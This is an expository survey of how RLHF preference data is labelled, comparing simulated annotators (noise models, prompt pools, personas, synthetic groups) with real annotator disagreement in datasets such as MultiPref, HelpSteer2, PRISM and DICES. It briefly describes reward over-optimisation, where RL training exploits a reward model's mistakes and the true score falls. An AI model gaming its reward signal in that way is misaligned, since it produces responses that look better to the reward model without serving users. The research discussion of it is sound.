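# Simulated and real human annotators in preference data: how far simulated disagreement generalises

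## What is a simulated annotator, and what should it imitate?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on people's choices. The training data consists of preference pairs, in which an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The method suits qualities such as politeness or tone, where there is no single correct response, and people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

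A simulated annotator is a program that chooses between two responses in place of a human. Researchers who study RLHF often use one because collecting human choices is slow and expensive. The program may be a language model instructed to judge, or a formula that scores both responses and adds some randomness to the choice.

People's disagreements about which response is better follow patterns. Some pairs of responses split almost any group of annotators, and some annotators consistently agree with each other. Simulated annotators can disagree as often as people do without reproducing either pattern.

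### From choices to a training signal

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual pipeline in three stages. Developers first take a model that has learned to predict text and fine-tune it on good responses that people wrote. They then collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them, whose scores are meant to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. A penalty keeps the model close to the fine-tuned version, because without it training tends to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of improving the responses.

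One example comes from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the responses of many models. The prompt is a question about who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma, and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The annotator chose the second response, and the reward model learns only from that choice.

The step from choices to scores usually rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. It gives each response a reward r and sets

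P(A preferred to B) = logistic(r_A − r_B), where logistic(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A lead of 1.1 gives 75%, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes none of them, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself.

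Bradley–Terry gives each response one reward, the same for every annotator. If two people choose differently, the model treats their choices as random draws from the same distribution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as deliberately minimal and useful because it yields a simple training objective. It lists other influences on real labels, namely ambiguity, fatigue, task instructions, rater expertise and disagreement about values. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that choices can also be cyclic, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, which no single set of scores can reproduce. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives a simpler example of failure. When some users want detailed answers and others want short ones, a single Bradley–Terry reward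 scores the two responses equally, which matches neither group's preferences.

Much of the disagreement is lost before training starts. When several people label the same pair, developers commonly keep only the majority choice, so a 3–2 vote looks the same as a 5–0 vote. With two annotators, there may be no majority. In one corpus that *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines, two experts labelled each item and disagreed 50.1% of the time, so a tie-breaking convention would decide about half the "majority" labels. Some researchers instead keep the vote shares as soft labels. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) compares reward models trained on majority labels with those trained on soft labels. A soft label records how divided people were on a pair, but not who chose which response.

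### What there is to imitate

If five people label the same hundred pairs twice, a month apart, their thousand labels can differ for four kinds of reasons.

Variation in preference labels has four sources. The first is the item. Nearly everyone will prefer the right name for a president, while two poems about autumn may divide annotators. The second is the annotator's general habits, such as a tendency to pick the response shown first or to call a tie whenever the interface allows it. The third is annotator-by-item taste. A person may like short answers to factual questions and long ones to medical questions, and so agree with different colleagues on different items. The fourth is inconsistency within one annotator, who gives a different answer to the same pair the second time. This includes label noise, which is random error unrelated to the item or to anyone's tastes.

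Some evidence exists for each of the parts that concern people, though much of it comes from related labelling tasks rather than preference pairs. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) looks at four annotators who judged whether one sentence follows from another. One chose "neutral" most often and "entailment" least often, and another used "contradiction" more than anyone else. This shows that such habits exist, but four people are too few to establish how common they are.

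*Who and What?* (2026) suggests that variation in text annotation may come more from how individuals differ on certain items than from annotator characteristics or items alone. If so, a list of demographic traits may not be enough to simulate how people annotate.

Annotators are inconsistent to different degrees. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) divides the variation in each annotator's answers within a theme by the variation expected at random, so a ratio of 1 means the answers are no more consistent than random ones. In a dataset called PluriHarms, most annotators fell below 1, and the ratios spread out continuously, with no distinct group of bad annotators. Dropping a few careless people would therefore not leave a clean dataset. The measure is indirect, since answers within a theme can also vary because the items really differ, but a simulator that gives everyone the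 same error rate does not reproduce this spread.

### Four ways to simulate annotators

The oldest approach assumes a fixed "true" reward and adds noise. With random flips, the program picks the response with the higher reward and then reverses the choice with some fixed probability, perhaps 10%. With Boltzmann choice, the chance of error depends on how close the two rewards are:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(β r_A) / (exp(β r_A) + exp(β r_B)) = logistic(β(r_A − r_B)).

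β is the rationality parameter. At β = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at β = 1 the formula is Bradley–Terry again. As β grows, the program picks the higher reward more reliably. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) divides by β where other papers multiply, so a large β there means noisier labels.

*DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) simulated annotators before testing an annotation interface on people. The interface breaks long responses into short claims, ranks the claims by relevance and links similar ones. In the simulation, a language model scored the helpfulness of each text from 0 to 1, and a Boltzmann rule turned the scores into choices, with β running from 0 to 10. Shi and colleagues used 50 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preferences collected by Anthropic, after removing short responses, pairs of very unequal length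 and topics that need specialist knowledge. Accuracy, meaning agreement with the HH-RLHF label, rose with β, and at every level it was higher when judging by ranked and linked claims than by whole responses.

They describe β = 10 as close to fully rational, but whether it is depends on the scale of the rewards that β multiplies. If two whole responses score 0.6 and 0.5, a simulated annotator with β = 10 still picks the worse one 27% of the time, and one with β = 1 chooses almost at random.

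Shi and colleagues used the simulation only to see whether their method helps annotators who choose less reliably, and they do not claim that a language model captures the nuance of human behaviour. They then ran a study with 160 people, whose accuracy rose from 61.6% with an ordinary interface to 66.3% with theirs. The simulation could not represent two annotators who wanted different things from an answer, because each strategy had one score per response and β set only how faithfully the choices followed it.

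The approach is older than its use with language models. In 2021, Lee, Smith and colleagues built *B-Pref*, a benchmark of simulated "teachers" that compare clips of simulated robots. Earlier work had mostly used a perfect teacher. B-Pref kept that one and added five others, each with a single flaw: one that chooses by the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, one that flips 10% of labels, one that skips pairs in which neither clip shows much of the desired behaviour, one that calls close pairs equal, and one that gives more weight to the end of a clip. The two leading learning methods they tested often did badly with the Boltzmann and label-flipping teachers, so even crude noise can change how good a method looks. Lee and colleagues say that any single flaw may not model a real person exactly.

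Research on language models adopted the fixed reward as a "gold" reward model, a large reward model that stands in for people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used one with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs and then trained smaller reward models on those labels. This gave them a true score for every response, which no human study can cheaply provide, and let them measure reward over-optimisation. As they optimised harder against a small reward model, the gold score rose at first and later fell. They always labelled the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one, so their simulated annotators never disagree. They had tried sampling the labels instead but found the results noisier.

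Aouad and colleagues ran a larger version, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 300,000 comparisons, and labelled the comparisons with and without sampling from the Bradley–Terry formula. Sampling changed 33.6% of the labels, which implies that two annotators sampled independently in this way would agree on between 55% and 66% of the pairs. The main finding, that the best gold score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, still held with sampled labels, although the fit was a little looser. This is good evidence that the trend holds under heavy noise of this kind. They leave the test with human preferences to future work.

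All of this disagreement comes from inconsistency. Random flips make disagreement equally likely on every pair, even the easy ones. Boltzmann choice better captures how disagreement varies between pairs, since close pairs split more. But the simulated population still shares a single ranking of the responses, so two annotators disagree no more often than one annotator would when labelling the same pair twice. Giving each annotator a different β would make some more erratic than others, but they would all still have the same preferences.

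To simulate annotators who differ from one another, researchers can vary the language model, the wording of the instructions or the examples in the prompt, treating each combination as a separate annotator. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, combined 13 such annotators with random flips of 25% of the labels. The differences between annotators can persist across items, because a given prompt may bias labels the same way each time. They can also vary by item. Liu (2026), in *What Is Actually Being Annotated?*, rewrote labelling prompts without changing their meaning and found that labels varied substantially on an interpretive task and were more stable on a factual one.

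The differences come from a model's sensitivity to wording, and nobody has matched them to differences among people, though people too might be expected to differ more over interpretation than over facts. The differences may also be too small. On 300 samples in *TaP* (2025), language-model annotators agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, while human annotators agreed close to 80% of the time. A variant of the pool uses whole reward models as its members. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) counts each reward model's preferred response as one synthetic vote, and *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses eight public reward models as the raters and users. Such models may have been tuned to different objectives, so their differences are less accidental than those between two phrasings of a prompt, but they are still differences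 between training recipes.

Persona prompting is meant to imitate a person's tastes directly. The prompt describes a person, and the language model predicts what that person would choose. In *SynthesizeMe!* (2025), for example, the judge model is given a conversation, two completions and a persona, and must pick the completion that the described person is more likely to prefer. The descriptions can come from many sources. *Sleepless Nights, Sugary Days* (2025) mentions earlier work that drew personas from US census data and used them to generate a whole set of prompts and feedback without human users. According to *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026), persona prompting has become a common substitute for human input where recruiting people is slow or costly, and its output is increasingly used to train language models.

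In principle, a persona can produce every part of disagreement structure. For example, a vegetarian persona might mark down a steak recipe and otherwise choose like everyone else, which is annotator-by-item taste. In practice, the persona only describes a person, and the model has to infer what that person would choose. It may rely on a stereotype or fail to connect the description to the choice at all. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) reports that adding a persona often changed a language-model judge's initial preference into a tie.

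With synthetic preference groups, researchers specify the link themselves instead of asking a model to guess it. Poddar and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a dataset that rates responses on helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness, and invented users who each care about only one of the four. *CoPL* (2025) describes two versions of the benchmark. The four-group version drops only the pairs on which all groups agree. The two-group version drops every pair that both groups label alike, so only controversial pairs remain. Because users then always agree with their own group and never with the other, two random users agree half the time if the groups are equal in size.

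These groups are useful for testing whether a method can detect camps that exist. Their users differ only in lasting tastes and never waver in them, and the researchers chose how many groups there are and what divides them.

### Three populations that agree 62.5% of the time

A small calculation shows how little we can infer from an agreement rate. Three hypothetical populations of annotators label a long list of response pairs, where A is the more popular response in each pair.

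In the noisy population, everyone prefers A, but each label is wrong a quarter of the time, at random. Two annotators agree if both labels are A or both are B, which happens with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

In the camp population, nobody makes mistakes. Three quarters of the people prefer A on every pair, and one quarter prefer B on every pair. Two random annotators agree if they come from the same camp, which again has probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

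In the mixed population, everyone picks A on a quarter of the pairs, and the labels split 50/50 on the rest. Agreement is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

Correcting for chance does not help. If the interface shuffles the order of the responses, chance agreement is 50%, and Cohen's kappa over the pooled labels is 0.25 in all three populations. Other measurements do separate them:

| | Noisy population | Camp population | Mixed population |
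|---|---|---|---|
| Two random annotators agree | 62.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| One annotator agrees with their own earlier label | 62.5% | 100% | 62.5% if the splits are coin tosses, 100% if they are lasting |
| Two particular annotators agree, over many pairs | about 62.5% for any two | 100% or 0% | depends on the cause of the splits |
| Three random annotators are unanimous | 43.75% | 43.75% | 43.75% |
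| Four random annotators are unanimous | 32% | 32% | 34% |
| Ten random annotators are unanimous | 6% | 6% | 25% |

Repeat labels separate noise from camps. In the noisy population people disagree with themselves exactly as often as they disagree with strangers. In the camp population they never disagree with themselves. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, turn this into a general identity. Code a choice of A as +1 and a choice of B as −1, and take each annotator's long-run average on a given pair. Let τ be the variance of those averages across annotators, a measure of lasting disagreement. Then

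disagreement between different annotators − disagreement of annotators with themselves = τ / 2.

In the noisy population, everyone averages +0.5, so τ is 0 and both disagreement rates are 37.5%. In the camp population, three quarters of the people average +1 and the rest average −1, so τ is 0.75. Half of τ is 37.5%, which accounts for all of the disagreement.

They also prove that the problem can't be solved for a given pair without repeat answers from the same annotator. If each label comes from an anonymous annotator who answers once, the labels can be used to estimate only the 75%, however many there are, so no test can reliably tell a noisy population from one with camps. They checked their results only on synthetic data built to match the theorems, which is reasonable for a mathematical claim. The identity assumes that an annotator's second answer is independent of the first, given their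 taste, so someone who remembers their first answer and repeats it will look more consistent than they are.

An annotator's choices across different pairs carry similar information, without anyone having to label a pair twice. In the noisy population, each person agrees with the majority on a random 75 or so of every 100 pairs, whereas in the camp population each person agrees with it on all 100 or none. To see this difference, a researcher needs to know who gave each label and needs several people to label the same pairs. *Whose Gold?* notes that few preference datasets have several annotators per item and also keep the individual labels. PRISM, for example, assigns one participant to each conversation, so no two people rate the same item.

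The share of unanimous pairs distinguishes the mixed population from the other two if each pair has enough labels. Three labels per pair are not enough, whatever numbers are chosen, because with three two-way labels either all three match or exactly one of the three pairings of labels does, so the agreement rate determines the share of unanimous pairs. Four labels barely help. With ten, a quarter of the mixed population's pairs are unanimous, compared with about one in eighteen for the other two populations.

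Even then, the 50/50 pairs remain ambiguous. The split may come from two groups with stable, opposing preferences, from people who choose at random each time because the choice is hard, or from people who find the responses equally good but could not mark a tie. Saravanan and colleagues show that all three produce identical anonymous labels. Asking the same annotators to judge a pair again can reveal the stable groups, but separating hard choices from real ties also requires giving annotators the option not to choose.

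What a developer should do next depends on the population. A Bradley–Terry reward model would be the same whether fitted to the noisy population or the camp population, with A ahead by 1.1 on every pair. For the noisy population, the obvious remedy is to collect more labels, since a majority of three picks A 84% of the time and a larger vote picks it more often. In the camp population, adding annotators to the vote only makes the bigger camp more certain to win, and a quarter of the users get the response they like less on every prompt. In the mixed population, voting produces an arbitrary label for three quarters of the pairs.

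A simulator with one true reward and a 25% flip rate exactly matches the agreement rate of all three populations, but it reproduces only the noisy one. A researcher who used it in place of the camp population would wrongly conclude that collecting more labels solves the problem.

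## How often do real annotators disagree about responses, and over what?

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports how often annotators disagreed in two datasets. In MultiPref, where four people judge every pair of responses, annotators chose opposite responses on 39% of the pairs, with at least one of them holding more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, a similar dataset, the share was 24%. Only combined labels had been published for the two datasets until Zhang and colleagues released the individual ones with the help of the datasets' creators.

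MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs. Its 189 annotators came from Prolific, an online platform for study participants. For each pair, they picked the better response or called a tie, and they marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, each with three to five annotators from a pool of roughly 1,000 US-based workers recruited by the data-labelling company Scale AI. They scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5 instead of choosing between the two. Zhang and colleagues inferred preferences from the difference in scores, counting a one-point gap as slight and a larger gap as significant.

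Quadratic weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This measure penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. Agreement is low in both datasets even though small disagreements are penalised lightly.

Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses on 15% of all pairs in HelpSteer2 and 11% in MultiPref, although MultiPref shows more disagreement when weaker preferences are also counted. The scoring method is a likely reason for this reversal. In HelpSteer2, the whole-number scores for two responses are often equal, which hides weak preferences, and an annotator may give scores two points apart more readily than they would click "significantly better" in MultiPref.

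The share of pairs with disagreement also depends on how many people label each pair. Suppose every annotator independently picks the less popular response 10% of the time. Two annotators then disagree on 18% of pairs, four are not unanimous on 34%, and ten are not unanimous on 65%, even though each annotator behaves the same way throughout. A simulated pool with two or ten annotators per pair therefore does not reproduce MultiPref's underlying level of disagreement by matching its 39%.

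### What divides annotators

Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the apparent causes of disagreement into ten categories. Three of them then labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they applied the categories in the same way. They agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when the whole set of causes had to match. Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance but gave partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

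| Cause of disagreement | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 356 words or 53 words on whether a gold or silver necklace is the better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Two layouts for a comparison of Chongqing and Chengdu hot pot | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one response describes itself and the other shows a command line | 20% | 22% |
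| Errors in a response | An algorithm question to which one response gives a wrong answer | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for readers with different backgrounds | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal against refusal | Two ways of rejecting a hostile premise about Latinos | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to list acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
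| Compliance against refusal | Whether to help design a game about overthrowing the US government | 5% | 4% |
| Model capabilities | Whether to attempt a garbled sum or call it impossible to evaluate | 4% | 4% |

The columns add up to about 160% because many pairs have more than one cause. The samples are small, so gaps of a few points between the columns may be due to chance.

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Earlier research had found that annotators favour longer responses on average, and many simulated annotators share that bias. But Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often want different amounts of detail. If simulated annotators all had the same mild preference for long answers, they could reproduce the average and still agree on the necklace question, where real annotators split.

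What annotators disagree about depends heavily on the prompts, as refusals show. In a fifth of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, both responses decline the request but in different ways. The HelpSteer2 sample has no such pairs. If their true share in HelpSteer2 were also a fifth, a random sample of 50 pairs would contain none only about once in 70,000 draws. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from a set that Anthropic built to test harmlessness, and such prompts invite refusals. Someone who studied only HelpSteer2 would conclude that people rarely disagree about how a model should refuse.

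Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not annotator error. Their examples make this plausible, since a sensible person could choose either response in most of them. But the evidence does not fully support the conclusion, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators. They also coded only pairs on which annotators disagreed. Two responses to the same prompt often differ in length, so length will often look like the cause of a disagreement even when an annotator clicked carelessly. If pairs with unanimous votes differ in length just as often, length explains little of the disagreement.

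The "errors" row covers mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, which one annotator notices or minds and another does not. It is also easy to misread as covering annotators' own mistakes. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites Zhang and colleagues for the claim that pure annotation error accounts for fewer than 25% of the disagreements. But none of the ten categories covers misclicks or inattention, so the table doesn't estimate how common they are.

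### How data collection can hide disagreement

For a long time, the public version of HelpSteer2 understated how much its annotators disagreed. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the paper that introduced the dataset, reports that kappa for the helpfulness scores was initially 0.465. It reached 0.706 after the developers collected up to five annotations per sample, kept the three that agreed most, and took other steps.

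Keeping only the three closest labels raises agreement whatever the annotators are like. If five people chose between two responses by tossing a coin, at least three would always make the same choice. The three most similar labels would therefore be unanimous, and the published data would show perfect agreement among people who never read the responses. Scores from 1 to 5 leave more room for differences, but the effect goes in the same direction. The developers wanted to train a good reward model, and a cleaner average may help with that, but we can learn very little from the resulting kappa about how much people disagree.

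The original release also left out the samples with the highest disagreement, which is why it has about 10,000 pairs rather than the 12,000 that Zhang and colleagues count. Xu and colleagues point out that it gave only average scores; the individual annotations came later. Anyone who tuned a simulated annotator to the original release was therefore using data from which the developers had removed many of the dissenting annotations.

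Its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports even higher agreement. Of its 40,476 samples, 46% are general requests, 22% involve code, 20% are multilingual and 12% concern science and engineering. Specialists annotated the last three groups. Weighted kappa is 0.890 overall and above 0.8 in every group. It is just as high for general requests, which resemble those in HelpSteer2, although specialists may well agree more about whether code works. Better annotators alone are unlikely to explain a jump from 0.389 to 0.890. Discarding outlying labels, as the HelpSteer2 team did, would also raise kappa, so the difference between the two figures should not be read as a measure of how much opinion has converged.

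Disagreement also depends on what annotators are asked. *IndoPref* (2025), a preference dataset for Indonesian, had two independent groups of native speakers rate responses for relevance (whether the response addresses the request) and fluency (whether its language is correct and natural). Krippendorff's alpha between the groups was 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency, both close to the maximum of 1. The annotators also picked an overall favourite, but the two alphas do not cover that choice. People can agree almost perfectly that both responses are relevant and fluent and still disagree about which they prefer.

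### Who disagrees with whom

The evidence so far shows how much annotators disagree and what the pairs look like. To find out whether particular kinds of people take the same side, researchers need information about the annotators.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected survey answers and ratings of model responses from 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. Each participant first answered a survey about their background, values and wishes for a language model, then held up to six conversations on topics of their choice, some of which had to concern their values or something controversial. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset has 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

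Nearly everyone in the survey wanted models to be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. Ratings varied widely on whether a model should reflect the person's own values, with an average of 54. These ratings correlated only weakly with the reasons the same people later gave for preferring a particular response, so a persona prompt built from what someone says they want may predict their choices poorly.

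The models' ranking changed with the participants and the topics. Palm-2 fell four places when Kirk and colleagues counted only US participants, and mistral-7b rose seven places among participants in Africa. Zephyr-7b did well in controversial conversations and poorly in unguided ones. In the US sample, people who were not men tended to be worse off when only men chose the model than when a representative group did.

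In the US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of being a participant's favourite when it appeared with three others picked at random. Chance would give 25%, so participants shared some preference for it, but more than half would still have picked another model.

No two participants rated the same responses, so people in two regions may rank the models differently because they have different tastes or because they asked about different things. Kirk and colleagues found that identity predicts topics to some extent, with older participants, for example, talking more about elections and travel. To reduce the problem, they looked at clusters of nearly identical prompts, such as one in which seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within these clusters, although the models' answers also varied from one conversation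 to another.

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by drawing everyone's items from a single pool. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany, who each read five responses to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This gave 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response. They generated the responses with a model that had no safety training so that some would be offensive.

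Ratings of the same response differed in 85.3% of cases. This counts any difference on the five-point scale, including "disagree" against "strongly disagree", so it does not necessarily mean that raters disagreed far more than in MultiPref. If everyone found a response harmless, but half expressed this as "disagree" and half as "strongly disagree", three raters would give differing answers 75% of the time without disagreeing about whether the response is toxic.

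Ratings differed by demographic group. Men rated responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27.9% more sensitive than liberals did. Black participants gave sensitivity ratings 58% higher than White participants did, and people aged 51 to 60 found the responses 40.6% less helpful than the youngest group did. These percentages come from an ordinal regression, where they normally describe differences in the odds of giving a higher rating. If they do here, an 18% reduction in the odds turns a 50% chance of a rating above some level into 45%, and a 58% increase turns it into 61%. Such differences are noticeable across a population but don't predict one person's rating well.

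Low agreement within the groups supports this reading. For toxicity, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 among women and the same among men. It was 0.39 among liberals, 0.33 among conservatives, 0.44 among Black participants and 0.35 among White participants. Even people who share a gender or political leaning disagree a great deal, so a simulator that gives every member of a group the same preferences would get most of the disagreement wrong.

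Ali and colleagues also tested how the rating scale and the handling of disagreement affect training. They fine-tuned seven models on different versions of the toxicity ratings, using a method that learns directly from preferred and rejected responses without a reward model. Five-point ratings reduced toxicity by about 22% more than the same ratings converted to agree or disagree. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by about 53% more than using majority votes. It also left roughly three times as many labels to train on, which may account for part of that gain. A larger drop in toxicity does not necessarily mean that the model represents its raters better, since they disagreed about what was toxic.

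*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) collected far more safety ratings per conversation than the three to five ratings per item that most annotation projects collect. In one set, 123 people in the US each rated all 350 conversations, in which users tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. The researchers later excluded 19 raters for low-quality work, such as answering suspiciously fast, which left 104 ratings per conversation. A second set has 990 conversations, each with 60 to 70 ratings from people in the US and India. Raters judged single conversations rather than choosing between two responses, so the ratings show how people differ about safety, which is only one of the things annotators disagree about when they compare responses.

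The 104 raters called conversations safe about 60% of the time and unsafe 33% of the time, and were otherwise unsure. Trust and safety experts also labelled these conversations, and disagreed with the majority of raters on 34% of them. The experts called a conversation unsafe when the majority called it safe in 30% of all cases, and the reverse happened in only 4%. Adding more raters would not remove this disagreement, because the experts are stricter than the average rater.

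Which ethnic group agreed most depends on the measure. Latine raters had the highest agreement on a standard reliability measure, but White raters had the largest share choosing the most popular answer. The two measures can rank groups differently when one group uses a particular label more often, because its members' answers will then match more often whether or not they distinguish the same safe and unsafe conversations. A claim that a simulated group is "as cohesive" as a real one therefore depends on which measure the researcher chose.

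Some of the disagreement in DICES may also come from how Aroyo and colleagues combined each rater's answers. Each rater answered 16 detailed questions, and a single "yes" marked the whole conversation as unsafe. If a rater had an independent 2% chance of mistakenly answering "yes" to each question, they would mark 28% of harmless conversations as unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from rater error and poor task design.

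### Experts with different standards

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 to invented messages about mental health. The psychiatrists had a detailed guide to eight qualities, such as empathy, correctness and potential harm, and practised together for 90 minutes before rating on their own.

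Jafari and colleagues found that psychiatrists agreed poorly on every quality they rated. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects differences between the responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and a common rule of thumb treats anything under 0.40 as poor. The psychiatrists' ratings were slightly further apart for responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts than for those about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, by 0.14 points on a five-point scale.

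The experts disagreed most about boundaries, meaning how clearly a response states the limits of an AI system. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 332 of the 360 responses a score of 2, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A scored 4. In interviews afterwards, Expert C said that a high score required the response to state explicitly that it came from an AI and not from a professional. Expert A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy.

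The interviews suggested broader differences in how the experts judged responses. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt the user. Expert B cared most about whether the response would keep someone engaged and lead them to seek help, and saw a safe but cold answer as a failure. Expert C placed more weight on culture and on how little the model knows about the user's life. An average of their scores may not reflect any of these approaches.

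The boundaries example is convincing because the stated rule closely fits the scores. The wider claim that each expert applied a coherent philosophy is less well supported. Jafari and colleagues note that Expert C also gave the highest scores on the two harm scales, and they interpret this as Expert C seeing more harm. Elsewhere they say that 5 was the best score on every scale, which would mean Expert C saw the least harm. Three people are enough to show that principled disagreement among experts exists, but not how common it is.

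It is also unclear how much of this disagreement would remain in preference pairs. If one expert scores two responses 4 and 5 and a stricter colleague scores them 2 and 3, their ratings never match, yet both prefer the second response. Expert C's rule would matter in a pair where only one response mentions that it comes from an AI, and otherwise would mostly produce ties. Researchers who use rating data to calibrate a simulated annotator for pairs will build in too much disagreement unless they first remove differences in strictness.

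### Disagreement depends on the responses on offer

Annotators can only disagree about differences between the responses they see. When people tell a chatbot that they are struggling with a loss, some would like a reply that draws on their faith and others would like a secular one. If annotators are shown two secular replies, their choices will not reveal this difference in preference, however many annotators compare them.

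Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that real annotators often disagree about responses. They surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts and chose among four responses to each. Three responses varied along a known dimension of values (for example, one traditional, one secular and one balanced), and the fourth was a Llama model's default answer. The team then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English, the models almost always leaned towards secular values and self-expression, which matched only 41% of the people's scores. In 60–80% of cases, four ordinary responses from a model included none that leaned towards tradition, or none that leaned towards economic and physical security.

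Within each country, most people's average choices were near the middle, with many others spread out in every direction. This looks quite unlike the synthetic preference groups in which each user cares about exactly one thing. Some of the spread is probably chance, because each person's position on a dimension is based on only about seven prompts. Someone who chose at random would also land near the middle on average.

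To bring out more differences, the team asked a single model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values, which raised the share of sets with at least one traditional response from 15% to 60%. They used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in the same five countries. For the opening prompt of each conversation, annotators chose among three deliberately varied responses and one ordinary one. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and 44% include the annotator's explanation of the choice in their own words.

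The most useful part of the dataset for studying disagreement is the 2,582 prompts that at least ten people annotated, which is enough to begin identifying which prompts divide people. The typical annotator also made 67 comparisons, versus 19 in PRISM, so there is more data on which annotators tend to agree with each other.

Community Alignment uses varied responses chosen to expose differences in values. Such responses tend to produce more disagreement, so the dataset is a poor guide to how often annotators disagree in ordinary preference data. Simulated annotators that match people on its prompts may still disagree too much, or over the wrong things, when both responses come from the same model with its usual settings.

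## How much of that disagreement reflects stable preferences?

When people compare the same two chatbot responses a second time, they often change their minds. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called a response "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

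A simulator should copy lasting differences between people and treat careless answers as errors. Suppose each of the ten annotators had a fixed favourite in every pair and sometimes picked the other response by mistake. An error rate of 20% would give the observed consistency, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This is close to the 25% of labels that AlpacaFarm flips at random, but the same calculation gives 15% for strong preferences and 29% for slight ones.

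These estimates are rough. Even if we treat the 75 comparisons as independent, the true consistency could be from about 57% to 79%. A switch from a preference to a tie also counted as a change. The participants compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so no two people judged the same pair. We therefore don't know how often people would disagree on those pairs, and can't calculate how much of that disagreement reflects stable preferences.

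*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) reports agreement both within and between people for a different task, labelling techniques of social influence in texts. Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.442 between a person's first and repeated labels and was about 0.32 between different people. The higher agreement within people is evidence of lasting differences between them, but individuals were still far from consistent. Some of the changes in their labels may reflect learning, since the annotators gained experience between the two rounds.

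### Why people change their answers

In a much larger retest, from medical ethics, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025, *Moral Change or Noise?*) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each person took part in three to five sessions and saw six of the comparisons twice per session, with the patients and their details reordered each time. On average, people departed from their own usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. At a 20% departure rate, two answers from the same person differ up to 32% of the time, the same as in the chatbot study.

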